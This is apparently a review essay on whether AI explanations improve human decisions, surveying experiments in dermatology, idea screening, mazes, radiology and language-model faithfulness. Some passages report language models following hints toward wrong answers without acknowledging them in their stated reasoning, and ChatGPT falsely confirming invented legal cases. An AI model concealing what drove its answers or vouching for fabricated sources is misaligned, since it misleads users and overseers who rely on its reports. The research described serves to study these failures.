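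Vague criteria may persuade because nearly any mole meets them. The texts in the experiment rarely mentioned absent signs, but they often cited features that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the AI mistook a dysplastic nevus, a mole that looks irregular but isn't cancer, for melanoma. According to the text, one half of the mole did not match the other. A lay person could see in the photograph that this was true, but she needed to know how often harmless moles look like that, and the text gave her no way to find out.

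A poor explanation still has some content, so this result doesn't show that content makes no difference. The dermatologists' ratings were also imprecise, with only fair to moderate agreement between them. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* lists the effect of uninformative explanations on an answer's persuasiveness as a question for further study. There is better evidence that people are bad at judging the content of a fluent explanation than that they ignore it.

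### Rejecting good ideas

In the medical experiments, all wrong answers count equally. When people screen applications, accepting a weak idea and rejecting a good one have different consequences. A weak idea that gets through usually faces further scrutiny, but a good idea that a screener rejects may never get a second look.

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 submissions to a competition for projects on global health equity, for a total of 3,002 decisions. Some screeners worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or fail each submission, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* reports that 72 of the screeners were experts and that the model was GPT-4. Screeners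 who saw AI recommendations were nine percentage points more likely to fail a submission than those who worked alone.

Compared with bare recommendations, the rationales made screeners rely more on the AI without improving their decisions. Screeners followed the AI most readily when it recommended rejection. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, an article on the 2026 version of the research, that screeners given rationales rejected substantially more ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The researchers think screeners relied on the text instead of checking for themselves, and so overrode fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations.

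*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the same research by the consultancy Okoone, reports that people agreed with the AI roughly 75% of the time with or without rationales, compared with 54% for people working alone. If those figures are right, the rationales had little effect on how often people agreed with the AI, and the damage came from which recommendations they followed. Okoone also reports that the researchers link the result to negativity bias, the tendency to give more weight to bad points than good ones. A written list of faults gives a screener something definite to act on, while the merits of an unusual idea are harder to put into words.

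The researchers have changed their interpretation of this experiment. The Harvard summary of the 2024 working paper describes the rationales as particularly effective, especially for subjective criteria, because they made people more likely to follow the AI. In the 2025 version, both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone. According to Wright, the 2026 version finds an improvement only for recommendations without rationales. Both later versions find that adding rationales does not improve decisions, so this finding is more secure than the claim that rationales cancel the benefit of the advice.

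According to Okoone, the standard of quality was the judgement of four experts, so a "wrong" rejection is one that they would not have made. Nobody knows yet whether the rejected projects would have succeeded.

### When expertise protects

Xu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 153 primary care physicians, whose results differed from those of the lay people. The physicians had the much harder task of looking at photographs of skin conditions and typing in their three most likely diagnoses, with no list of options. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Advice from an AI with an expected accuracy of 79% raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

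Text explanations were the least useful addition. Physicians gained 17.7 points with them and 25.8 points with the prediction and confidence alone, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Wrong advice hardly affected their accuracy with any of the four displays. According to Zewe, Xu's interpretation is that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI's against their own training, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion.

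That interpretation is plausible, but steady accuracy is weak evidence for it here. The physicians started at 11.5%, so their accuracy could fall by at most 11.5 percentage points, while the lay people started at 69.7% and could fall much further. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but her score doesn't change. The physicians could therefore have accepted a lot of wrong advice without their accuracy falling noticeably.

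To separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty, Xu and colleagues gave 320 medical students the same cases as the physicians. Participants counted as deferential if they got at least some cases right when the AI was right but none when it was wrong. The share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among students than among physicians (confidence interval 0.4 to 13 points).

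This measure mixes deference with lack of skill. Each physician saw about two or three wrong predictions. If physicians ignored the AI in those cases and were right 11.5% of the time, about three-quarters of them would still get every one wrong and count as deferential. Students who knew less would be classed as deferential more often, even if they thought independently. This also affects the finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate without AI (65.8%) than the rest (72.5%). Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but the measure would produce some of the same pattern anyway, because it classes unskilled people as deferential.

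In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, competent students who were suitably unsure of themselves lost 12.4 points from explanations when the AI was wrong, compared with 4.9 points for the whole group. Overconfident novices gained 9.9 points overall. Competent students have more right answers to lose, and because they know they might be mistaken, a good argument can change their minds. Overconfident novices start with more wrong answers, which an explanation may persuade them to give up.

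Experts therefore have more correct answers that bad advice could overturn, but they are also better at recognising bad advice. General medical training does not seem to guarantee that the second effect outweighs the first, since text misled the doctors and students in Kayser and colleagues' experiment even though they knew how to read chest X-rays. A little knowledge might even make an explanation more persuasive. A student who has learned that asymmetry is a sign of melanoma will find a text about asymmetry convincing, while a dermatologist who has seen thousands of asymmetrical but harmless moles has a reason to doubt it.

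Explanations can make specialists more confident too. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, on the first of the two melanoma experiments with dermatologists, reports that explanations significantly increased the dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and increased their trust in the system, but did not improve their accuracy. In the second experiment, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, average accuracy rose, but not everyone improved: 34 of the 76 dermatologists did better with explanations than with advice alone, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

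Explanations can also make people's confidence match their accuracy more closely. Among the physicians in Xu and colleagues' study, the correlation between the two was 0.49 with text explanations and 0.08 without AI, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. For lay people, text explanations made the match worse when the AI was wrong. A closer match could be useful even if a physician's own diagnoses are no more accurate, because a physician who knows when she is unsure can refer the patient to a specialist.

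Any protection that expertise gives may depend on the physician forming her own view first. In both of Xu and colleagues' experiments, some participants gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's advice. The others saw the advice from the start, then reconsidered their answer without it on screen. The order did not significantly affect overall accuracy in the second round. But when the advice came first, the deferential share was an average of 8.4 points higher among lay people, which was not significant, and 19 points higher among physicians who had text explanations. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu describes the deference among these physicians as particularly strong.

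The reason may be that a physician who has already committed to a diagnosis can compare the text with it. If she reads the text first and it says that a rash has the ring shape typical of Lyme disease, she may look for a ring and overlook whatever doesn't fit. But the evidence for the 19-point rise is weak. The 153 physicians were split among eight combinations of display and order, so each group had about 19 people, and the rise amounts to three or four physicians.

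## When an explanation lets the user check the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the user verify the answer, and makes doing so easier than solving the problem herself. They argue that most explanations fail because they don't help the user do this. For example, if an AI cites a mole's asymmetry to explain its diagnosis, a lay person can confirm that the mole is asymmetrical without learning whether it is cancerous.

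Their main example is a maze. An AI's answer is that a route leads from the entrance to the exit, and its explanation is a line along that route. Without the line, the user would have to trust the answer or search the maze herself. She can trace the line in a few seconds, and if it never crosses a wall, the answer is right. A heat map of a mole doesn't let a dermatologist check a diagnosis this way, because a model can respond to the right part of the photograph and still reach the wrong diagnosis, so she still has to diagnose the mole herself.

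Many problems in computer science are like the maze: finding a solution may take an extremely long time, but checking one is quick. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each link once.

Quick checking can make a user and an AI more accurate together than either is alone. In the formula A = p·c + (1 − p)·w, a perfect check raises c to 1, because the user recognises every right answer. The value of w becomes the share of the AI's errors that she can correct by solving the problem herself. If the AI is right in 60% of cases and she can solve 70% of the rest, the team gets 60% + (40% × 70%) = 88% right. Even an AI that is less accurate than its user can be worth consulting if its errors are this easy to spot.

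Whether a user can check an answer depends more on the task than on the format of the explanation. A user can confirm where Albert Einstein was born by reading a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia. But a user who sees highlighted praise for the special effects in a film review still cannot tell whether the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

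Small changes to a task can also leave the user unable to check the answer from the explanation. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits and ask which is closest to the start. A valid path to one exit shows that it can be reached, but the user would need the shortest path to each exit to know which is closest. Even in the simple maze, the check can only confirm an answer. If the line crosses a wall, the explanation is bad, but another route may exist, so the user has to start searching for one.

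Most real explanations can at best reveal a mistake, as the highlighted ruler does in the melanoma example. But a diagnosis can be correct even when the reason given for it is bad, so the doctor still has to diagnose the patient from scratch and saves no time.

The thesis implies that faithfulness matters little for a single decision. The line through the maze proves the answer correct whether or not the AI found the exit that way. Faithfulness matters more to a developer who wants to find out what is wrong with a model.

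Fok and Weld support the thesis with a table of 29 earlier results. In 21 of them, the explanation did not allow verification and the team did not achieve complementary performance. In five, the explanation allowed verification and the team succeeded. In the other three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, the teams succeeded without verifiable explanations, but they also succeeded when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. All 29 results fit the thesis, which is partly a reason for caution, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already public, and deciding which ones allow verification involves judgement. A better test would be to use the thesis to predict results that nobody has seen yet.

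### What an explanation can add for an ideal reasoner

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) approach the same question through decision theory. They start with an ideal reasoner who always chooses the action with the highest expected score. Let R(V) be her average score when she has information V. The value of an extra piece of information is how much it raises R.

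Let x be the input, such as a photograph of a mole, ŷ the model's prediction and z the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that

R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ)

so the explanation is worth nothing to her. The reason is that z is computed from x and ŷ. Anyone who knows both, and knows how the explanation method works, could produce z herself. If she has worked out that a mole with exactly this appearance is melanoma 30% of the time, a heat map computed from the same photograph leaves the figure at 30%. By the same argument, if she can see everything the model saw, its prediction is worth nothing to her either.

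No real user is like the ideal reasoner, who knows how likely melanoma is for every possible photograph and never gets tired. The proof is useful because it narrows down how an explanation could help a person. An explanation can save them the effort of getting the relevant information out of the input, or tell them something they didn't know about the model, for instance that it responds to rulers.

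Standard decision theory leaves out the value of saving effort. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) illustrates this with a secret locked in a safe. Learning the first 20 digits of the combination doesn't change what anyone should believe about the secret, so the standard calculation gives the digits no value. But they are valuable to someone who has to open the safe, and the calculation reflects this once it includes the effort of computation. The line through the maze is valuable in the same way, because the maze already determines the answer and the line spares the user the search.

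Guo and colleagues also measure how much of a task's useful information people already use without an explanation. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, most of the explanations contained almost no information about the right answer beyond what participants' own decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the lack of a clear gain in accuracy, but they applied it five years after the results first appeared.

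They found larger effects in an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, where unaided people did little better than chance. Highlighting the influential words raised accuracy by 10 points, showing similar reviews raised it by 8, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. Nobody can check an answer with random highlights, so most of the gain from the real ones may have come from people following a very accurate AI more often.

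### How effort and pay changed overreliance in mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats overreliance as a choice. In its account, people decide, though not necessarily consciously, whether getting a correct answer is worth the effort of checking the AI's.

Suppose, for example, that an AI is right 80% of the time, a hard maze takes ten minutes to solve, and the user never makes a mistake when solving or checking. Solving the maze herself removes a 20% risk of error, so it is worthwhile only if a correct answer is worth more than 50 minutes of effort to her (10 ÷ 0.2). Now suppose she can check a highlighted path in one minute. She spends that minute on every maze and another ten minutes solving the one in five where the path fails, for an average of three minutes per maze. Checking is then worthwhile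 if a correct answer is worth more than 15 minutes of effort (3 ÷ 0.2).

| Maze and explanation | Time to solve | Time to check | Value above which blind acceptance stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, no explanation | 10 min | – | 50 min |
| Hard, highlighted path | 10 min | 1 min | 15 min |
| Hard, written directions | 10 min | 8 min | 50 min |
| Easy, no explanation | 1 min | – | 5 min |
| Easy, highlighted path | 1 min | 0.5 min | 3.5 min |

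Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check. Higher pay for correct answers should also reduce it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five experiments with 731 online workers. Participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze, which was a grid of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. They had advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In the pilots, people without this advice were right 83.5% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's chosen exit, some also saw a highlighted path to it, and some saw the path as written directions ("left, up, right").

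The main results below are coefficients from a statistical model, apparently on a log-odds scale. A positive number means less overreliance. The paper's text gives hardly any percentages.

| Change | Mazes | Reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
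| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| The same comparison, with a bonus for correct answers | Hard | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents per maze instead of 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

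On hard mazes, highlighted paths clearly reduced how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers, and this result held up with new participants. If the scale is log-odds, a reduction of 1.74 would take someone who accepted half of the wrong answers down to about 15%. The highlighted paths also raised accuracy on hard mazes. On easy mazes, the interval is too wide to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. Written directions did no better than no explanation at any level of difficulty.

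In another experiment, participants could give up some of their pay to get an explanation. They valued explanations more when they were easier to check, giving up about 19 more credits out of 100 (roughly two cents per maze) for a highlighted path than for written directions.

One display turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody who saw it accepted a wrong answer. But only 15 people saw it, with about three wrong answers each, so the true rate of accepting wrong answers could still be a few per cent. The display also needs a program that can detect where the path crosses a wall, and a developer could use that program to reject the AI's answer before anyone saw it.

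The mazes were favourable to explanations in other ways. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who looked could see the error. No participant faced a convincing explanation of a wrong answer, the kind that misled the lay people in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately chose perfect explanations and point out that real systems don't provide them.

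In two earlier experiments, the researchers had tried a different task, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages and the AI highlighted the text that contained its answer. The effects did not appear to be large, and the researchers stopped early. They suspect that even the hard version, with five paragraphs, was too easy because many participants could skim for the relevant words. That explanation is reasonable and fits the thesis, since highlights save little effort if users can find the answer almost as quickly themselves. But the positive results come from a task that the researchers adopted after another had failed.

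Few everyday explanations are as easy to check as a highlighted path. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says developers have few methods whose results take much less work to check than doing the task by hand.

### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

A written chain of reasoning might help a doctor find the step where a model went wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 radiologists in the United States. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan, typing in the diagnosis without a list of options. One group worked without AI help. Each of the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in a standard format, with a step-by-step explanation, or as a list of five possible diagnoses with a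 short justification for each.

Radiologists given step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those given the standard output. The second figure appears as "7.2%" in the abstract, but the detailed results show that it is in percentage points. The 7.2-point difference amounts to between one and two more correct diagnoses out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

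The radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations also received more accurate advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%. By the formula for team accuracy, five more points of AI accuracy add 5 × (c − w) points to the team's, which could be a large part of the 7.2. The standard output also gave some reasons, but it averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step version.

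Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. The advantage remained significant when they controlled for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. It was not significant in cases where every version of the model was right or every version was wrong, though advice may make the least difference in those cases.

The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but the data on wrong advice don't show that it did this better than the standard output. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time with step-by-step explanations and 25.0% to 30.6% of the time with the standard output. When the diagnosis was right but the step-by-step explanation contained an error, they followed it 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the explanation was sound. Radiologists who were checking the reasoning should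 have followed the diagnosis less often when the explanation was flawed.

Radiologists who saw lists did much worse. They followed a wrong top diagnosis between 63% and 80% of the time, perhaps because five named options made it harder to think of a sixth. Step-by-step reasoning was therefore associated with better error detection than a list was. No group of radiologists was as accurate as the model alone, which is consistent with Fok and Weld's claim about complementary performance.

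### Verbal logic and visual puzzles

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found an explanation that helped people both accept the AI's right answers and correct its wrong ones. They gave 20 students ten LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5. Another 20 students solved ten visual puzzles, which involved working out the pattern in a grid of shapes and choosing the missing panel. The researchers selected the problems so that the AI was right on six of the ten in each set.

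Some students saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw a language model's explanation, or the probability that the AI assigned to each option. Some students who were given LSAT questions saw an explanation that an expert had written for Bansal and colleagues' experiment. The table's middle columns correspond to c and w in the formula.

| Task and display | Right when AI was right | Right when AI was wrong | Accuracy |
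|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Puzzles, language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% (calculated) |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |

On the LSAT questions, the language model's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 points over its answers alone. Students who saw the explanations were the only group to beat the model's own accuracy of 60%, but they still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

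On the visual puzzles, explanations did not improve on the AI's answer. Students who worked alone got 24.6% right, and those with any form of AI support got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Students who were shown probabilities were the most accurate and corrected errors at the highest rate, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = .055 for correcting errors). With groups this small, the experiment can't show that probabilities are better than explanations for such puzzles.

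Another of the experiments, with 27 students, measured the effects of the AI's answer and its explanation separately. Accuracy on visual puzzles rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when students saw the answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

The contrast between the tasks fits the thesis only in part. An LSAT explanation is an argument about a text, so a reader can compare each step with the question. But an expert's explanation allows the same comparison, and it helped far less. The puzzle results also fit the thesis poorly. A rule such as "each row has one more triangle than the last" should be quick to test against the grid, so one might have expected explanations to help there. Cohen and colleagues suggest that translating words into shapes and positions takes effort. That may be right, but it shows how hard it is to predict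 which explanations people can check easily. Unless researchers measure the effort of checking separately, they can use it to explain almost any result afterwards.

The results may also have simpler causes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which explained the puzzles, had trouble counting shapes in some of them, so its explanations may have been poor. The probabilities for the puzzles came from a different model, which may have made different mistakes. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so showing those probabilities could not alert users to the errors. The LSAT result also needs replicating, because the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for correcting errors, one of which is probably a copying mistake.

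A system can also use probabilities to choose which cases a person handles. Cohen and colleagues calculated the effect of accepting the AI's answer to a puzzle whenever its two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and keeping the student's answer otherwise. This rule, called selective automation, would have answered 69.5% of puzzles correctly, nine percentage points more than the same students did with the probabilities on screen. The gain came almost entirely from accepting more of the AI's right answers, as the rule would have corrected slightly fewer of its wrong ones (31.2%) than the students did. No students worked under the rule, so the 69.5% is a benchmark rather than an experimental result.

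### Whether people read explanations

An explanation can only help users check an answer if they read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) studied trust and found that many participants barely looked at the explanations. People predicted whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with a suggestion from an AI that was right 73% of the time. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% did not follow it. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

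The hidden instruction exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it appeared in the easiest case, where every participant had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed. A person in that position has little reason to read on, and people did spend about half as long on the AI's advice when it matched their first choice. On their own, people were right 65.5% of the time. If their errors and the AI's were independent, an answer they agreed on would be right about 84% of the time. When they disagreed, the AI would be right only about 59% of the time, and an explanation would be much more useful.

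This is a sensible use of time, but it rarely catches a mistake that the person and the AI both make, because the AI's agreement confirms her view and gives her no reason to look for a flaw. When the AI agreed with them, participants changed their answer in only 0.68% of cases.

Spending longer on the AI's advice was not associated with better decisions. Final accuracy was 75.1% when people spent less than two seconds on the advice and 66.8% when they spent more than 20. People probably spent longer on cases they found difficult, so this doesn't show that reading was useless. Spillner and colleagues also note that accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after people saw the advice, so a glance was often enough to benefit from it. Designers can try to slow people down with prompts that force reflection, but more time will not help much if the explanation contains nothing people can check.

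### Decisions that nobody can check in advance

Developers often build explanations for predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or a defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld accept that no explanation can let a user verify these predictions, because the facts on file do not settle them.

Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can be useful without helping the user verify the answer. Information that reveals little about the case at hand, such as a summary of the model's accuracy, can help if it leads people to use their own knowledge better. For example, a probation officer who learns that a model is unreliable for very young defendants has reason to rely more on her own interview with one. This makes her more likely to decide well, even though she has not verified the prediction. The objection shows that "only" is too strong in Fok and Weld's thesis. It is less clear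 how often explanations help in this way, since the largest gains in Guo and colleagues' own reanalysis came from an experiment in which random highlights worked almost as well as real ones.

A user who can't check a forecast can still check some of the facts behind it. If an explanation lists three earlier convictions as the main reason for a high risk score, and the officer knows that the defendant has only one, she can have the record corrected and the score recalculated. Nobody will know for years whether the new score is right, but it will at least be based on the correct number of convictions.

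## Why explanations give a false sense of understanding and control

The probation officer could get the risk score corrected because the model had really used the number of convictions, she understood the explanation, and someone had the power to recalculate the score. If the number of convictions had not influenced the score, correcting it would have changed nothing. If she had misread the explanation, she might have corrected the wrong entry. If nobody would reopen the case, she would have known what was wrong but been unable to fix it. She could have felt equally well informed in each case.

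### Explanations that do not match the model

Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that a post-hoc explanation that comes from a second, simpler model built to imitate the original can't match the original completely. If it did, nobody would need the original. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about what the original does in one case in ten.

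A developer could find those cases by comparing the outputs of the two models, but the comparison would not reveal when the models give the same output for different reasons. In Rudin's example, a model uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Because both factors are correlated with race in the data, a simple imitation of the model could predict its outputs fairly well from race alone. This would give the false explanation that the model predicts someone will be arrested because he is black.

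Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica built a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the scores could still be unfair to black defendants, but fixing them would mean changing how COMPAS uses age and criminal history, because there would be no race variable to remove.

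Heat maps show which part of an image the model responded to, but not what it did with that part. Rudin shows heat maps of a dog photograph for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", and the two look essentially the same. Such maps tend to highlight edges whatever the label. People who demonstrate the method often show only the map for the correct label, so viewers see a highlighted dog and assume the model recognised it.

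Narrower statements about a model can be exactly true, contrary to Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong. If a lender reruns a refused application with a higher income and the model approves it, then a higher income would have led to approval. That statement is true but incomplete, since other changes might also have worked.

### What a language model's stated reasons show

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that a language model produces reasons for an answer the same way it produces any other text, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A real account of how it reached the answer would have to draw on its training data, its parameters or the internal activity behind that answer. If the model has no access to these, its explanation cannot reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one request may change both, but Sarkar argues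 that it does not solve this problem.

One of his examples is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and in legal databases. The reply read like the result of a search, but it came from the same system that had made up the cases.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) accepts Sarkar's argument but adds that asking a model for an explanation may influence how it reaches its answer. The argument shows that the stated reasons are not guaranteed to match the real ones, but they still could. People can often predict their own behaviour without knowing anything about their neurons, and a language model's training might likewise lead it to describe its own behaviour correctly.

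*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides evidence that a language model's explanations help somewhat in predicting its behavior. Other models predicted how a language model would behave, with and without its explanations. The explanations made these predictions 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate. Even for the best models, they corrected only about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong.

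Researchers can also change the input and see whether the explanation mentions the change. In an example from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. It chooses answer A and explains that staying late seems generous. When the researchers change the text to say that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model switches to B. Because adding "secretly" changed the answer, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it.

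*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this kind of test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a hint made a model switch to that answer. Young then checked in two ways whether the model's chain of thought acknowledged the hint. In one, a language model judged whether the reasoning openly depended on the hint. The other first searched for telltale words, and a panel of three language models judged the cases where the search found nothing.

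| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
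| All written hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods differ by 43 points when the hint is the professor's opinion, probably because a model can mention the professor without indicating that it followed him. The overall rate ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another by the single judge's count. Any figure for the faithfulness of stated reasoning therefore depends heavily on the model, the hint and the way researchers count.

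Someone who reads only the final answer is much less likely to learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the final answer about 28.6%. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the gap may simply arise because a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning.

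*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer and unsound if it cites one that didn't. In its example, a language model compares two candidates for a nursing job and favours a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man, by 74% to 26%. An explanation citing her problem-solving skills would be unsound if those skills made no difference, and incomplete if they did but her age or sex also counted. An employer checking for discrimination could be misled either way.

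Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, because no short text can list everything that affected an answer. When they replaced reasoning that had failed a hint test with three dots, the model's answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings. The reasoning had therefore influenced the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

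The researchers also had models write many explanations for the same question. When the hint came from a professor, one small model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 attempts, while two others stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hints were hidden in metadata or formatting.

This is a fair objection to calling every omission unfaithful, but it does little to help a user, who normally sees one explanation rather than 16. If every question had the same chance of a mention, a 90% chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would mean only about a 13% chance in each attempt (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.9).

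### Whether readable models help people notice errors

Rudin proposes using readable models for high-stakes decisions. She reports that three simple rules based on age and number of past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. If 1% of those entries contain a typing error, about 73% of completed forms will have at least one (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A judge can also see at once what the three rules leave out, whereas Rudin thinks many judges may not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime.

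Her evidence is strongest for this kind of data, where each case consists of a limited number of meaningful facts such as age. She accepts that complex models have a large advantage for photographs and that readability is harder to define there. But she expects developers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy.

A readable model improves decisions only if people use it well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), with four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Some participants saw the formula, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. The formula used either two or eight features of the apartment, but the researchers made sure both versions gave the same rounded prediction for all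 but one test apartment.

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing its predictions, so they did understand it better. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature version's predictions followed those, even though copying its predictions would have made them more accurate on average.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone, which made the predicted price too high. People who could see the formula had the information needed to spot the error, yet they stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices.

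The result was similar for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Unlike an invented apartment, it had a true price, so people's errors could be measured. People who had seen the model's formula made larger errors than those who had seen only its prediction, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

The later experiments suggest that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In one, participants estimated every price before seeing the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In another, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared for participants who saw a note pointing out the unusual layout.

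These results show that someone can understand a model well enough to predict its output and still fail to notice when that output is badly wrong. They don't refute Rudin's case for readable models, because the participants were lay people judging one apartment at a time. The experiments also didn't test whether readable models help people detect and debate bias and fix faults, which is part of her case.

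### How well people judge their own understanding

People often think they understand something in detail until they try to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. AI explanations could encourage this illusion because following one can feel like understanding the model. Specialists may be susceptible too. Sarkar cites a 2020 study of data scientists by Kaur and colleagues as evidence that people can over-trust tools meant to make models interpretable.

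*Knowing (Not) to Know* compares what people believed about their own ability with how well they did. In its first experiment, 149 German estate agents had to predict the listing prices of apartments to within 10%. For each apartment, they could predict the price themselves or hand the task to an AI without seeing its answer. Some first saw charts of how each feature, such as living space, generally affected the AI's predictions.

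The agents overestimated their own accuracy by 43.3 percentage points without the charts and by 29.3 points with them. With the charts, they were less confident (43.7% against 54.2%), but their actual accuracy was not statistically significantly different (14.4% against 10.8%). They also handed over more predictions (54% against 41%), and the average error across all predictions fell from about €335,000 to €184,000. The AI alone would have had an average error of about €114,000.

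The charts therefore gave the agents a more realistic view of themselves, but made them no better at guessing what price the AI would predict. Even so, their trust in the AI rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale. If the researchers had measured only trust, they might have concluded that the agents now understood the AI.

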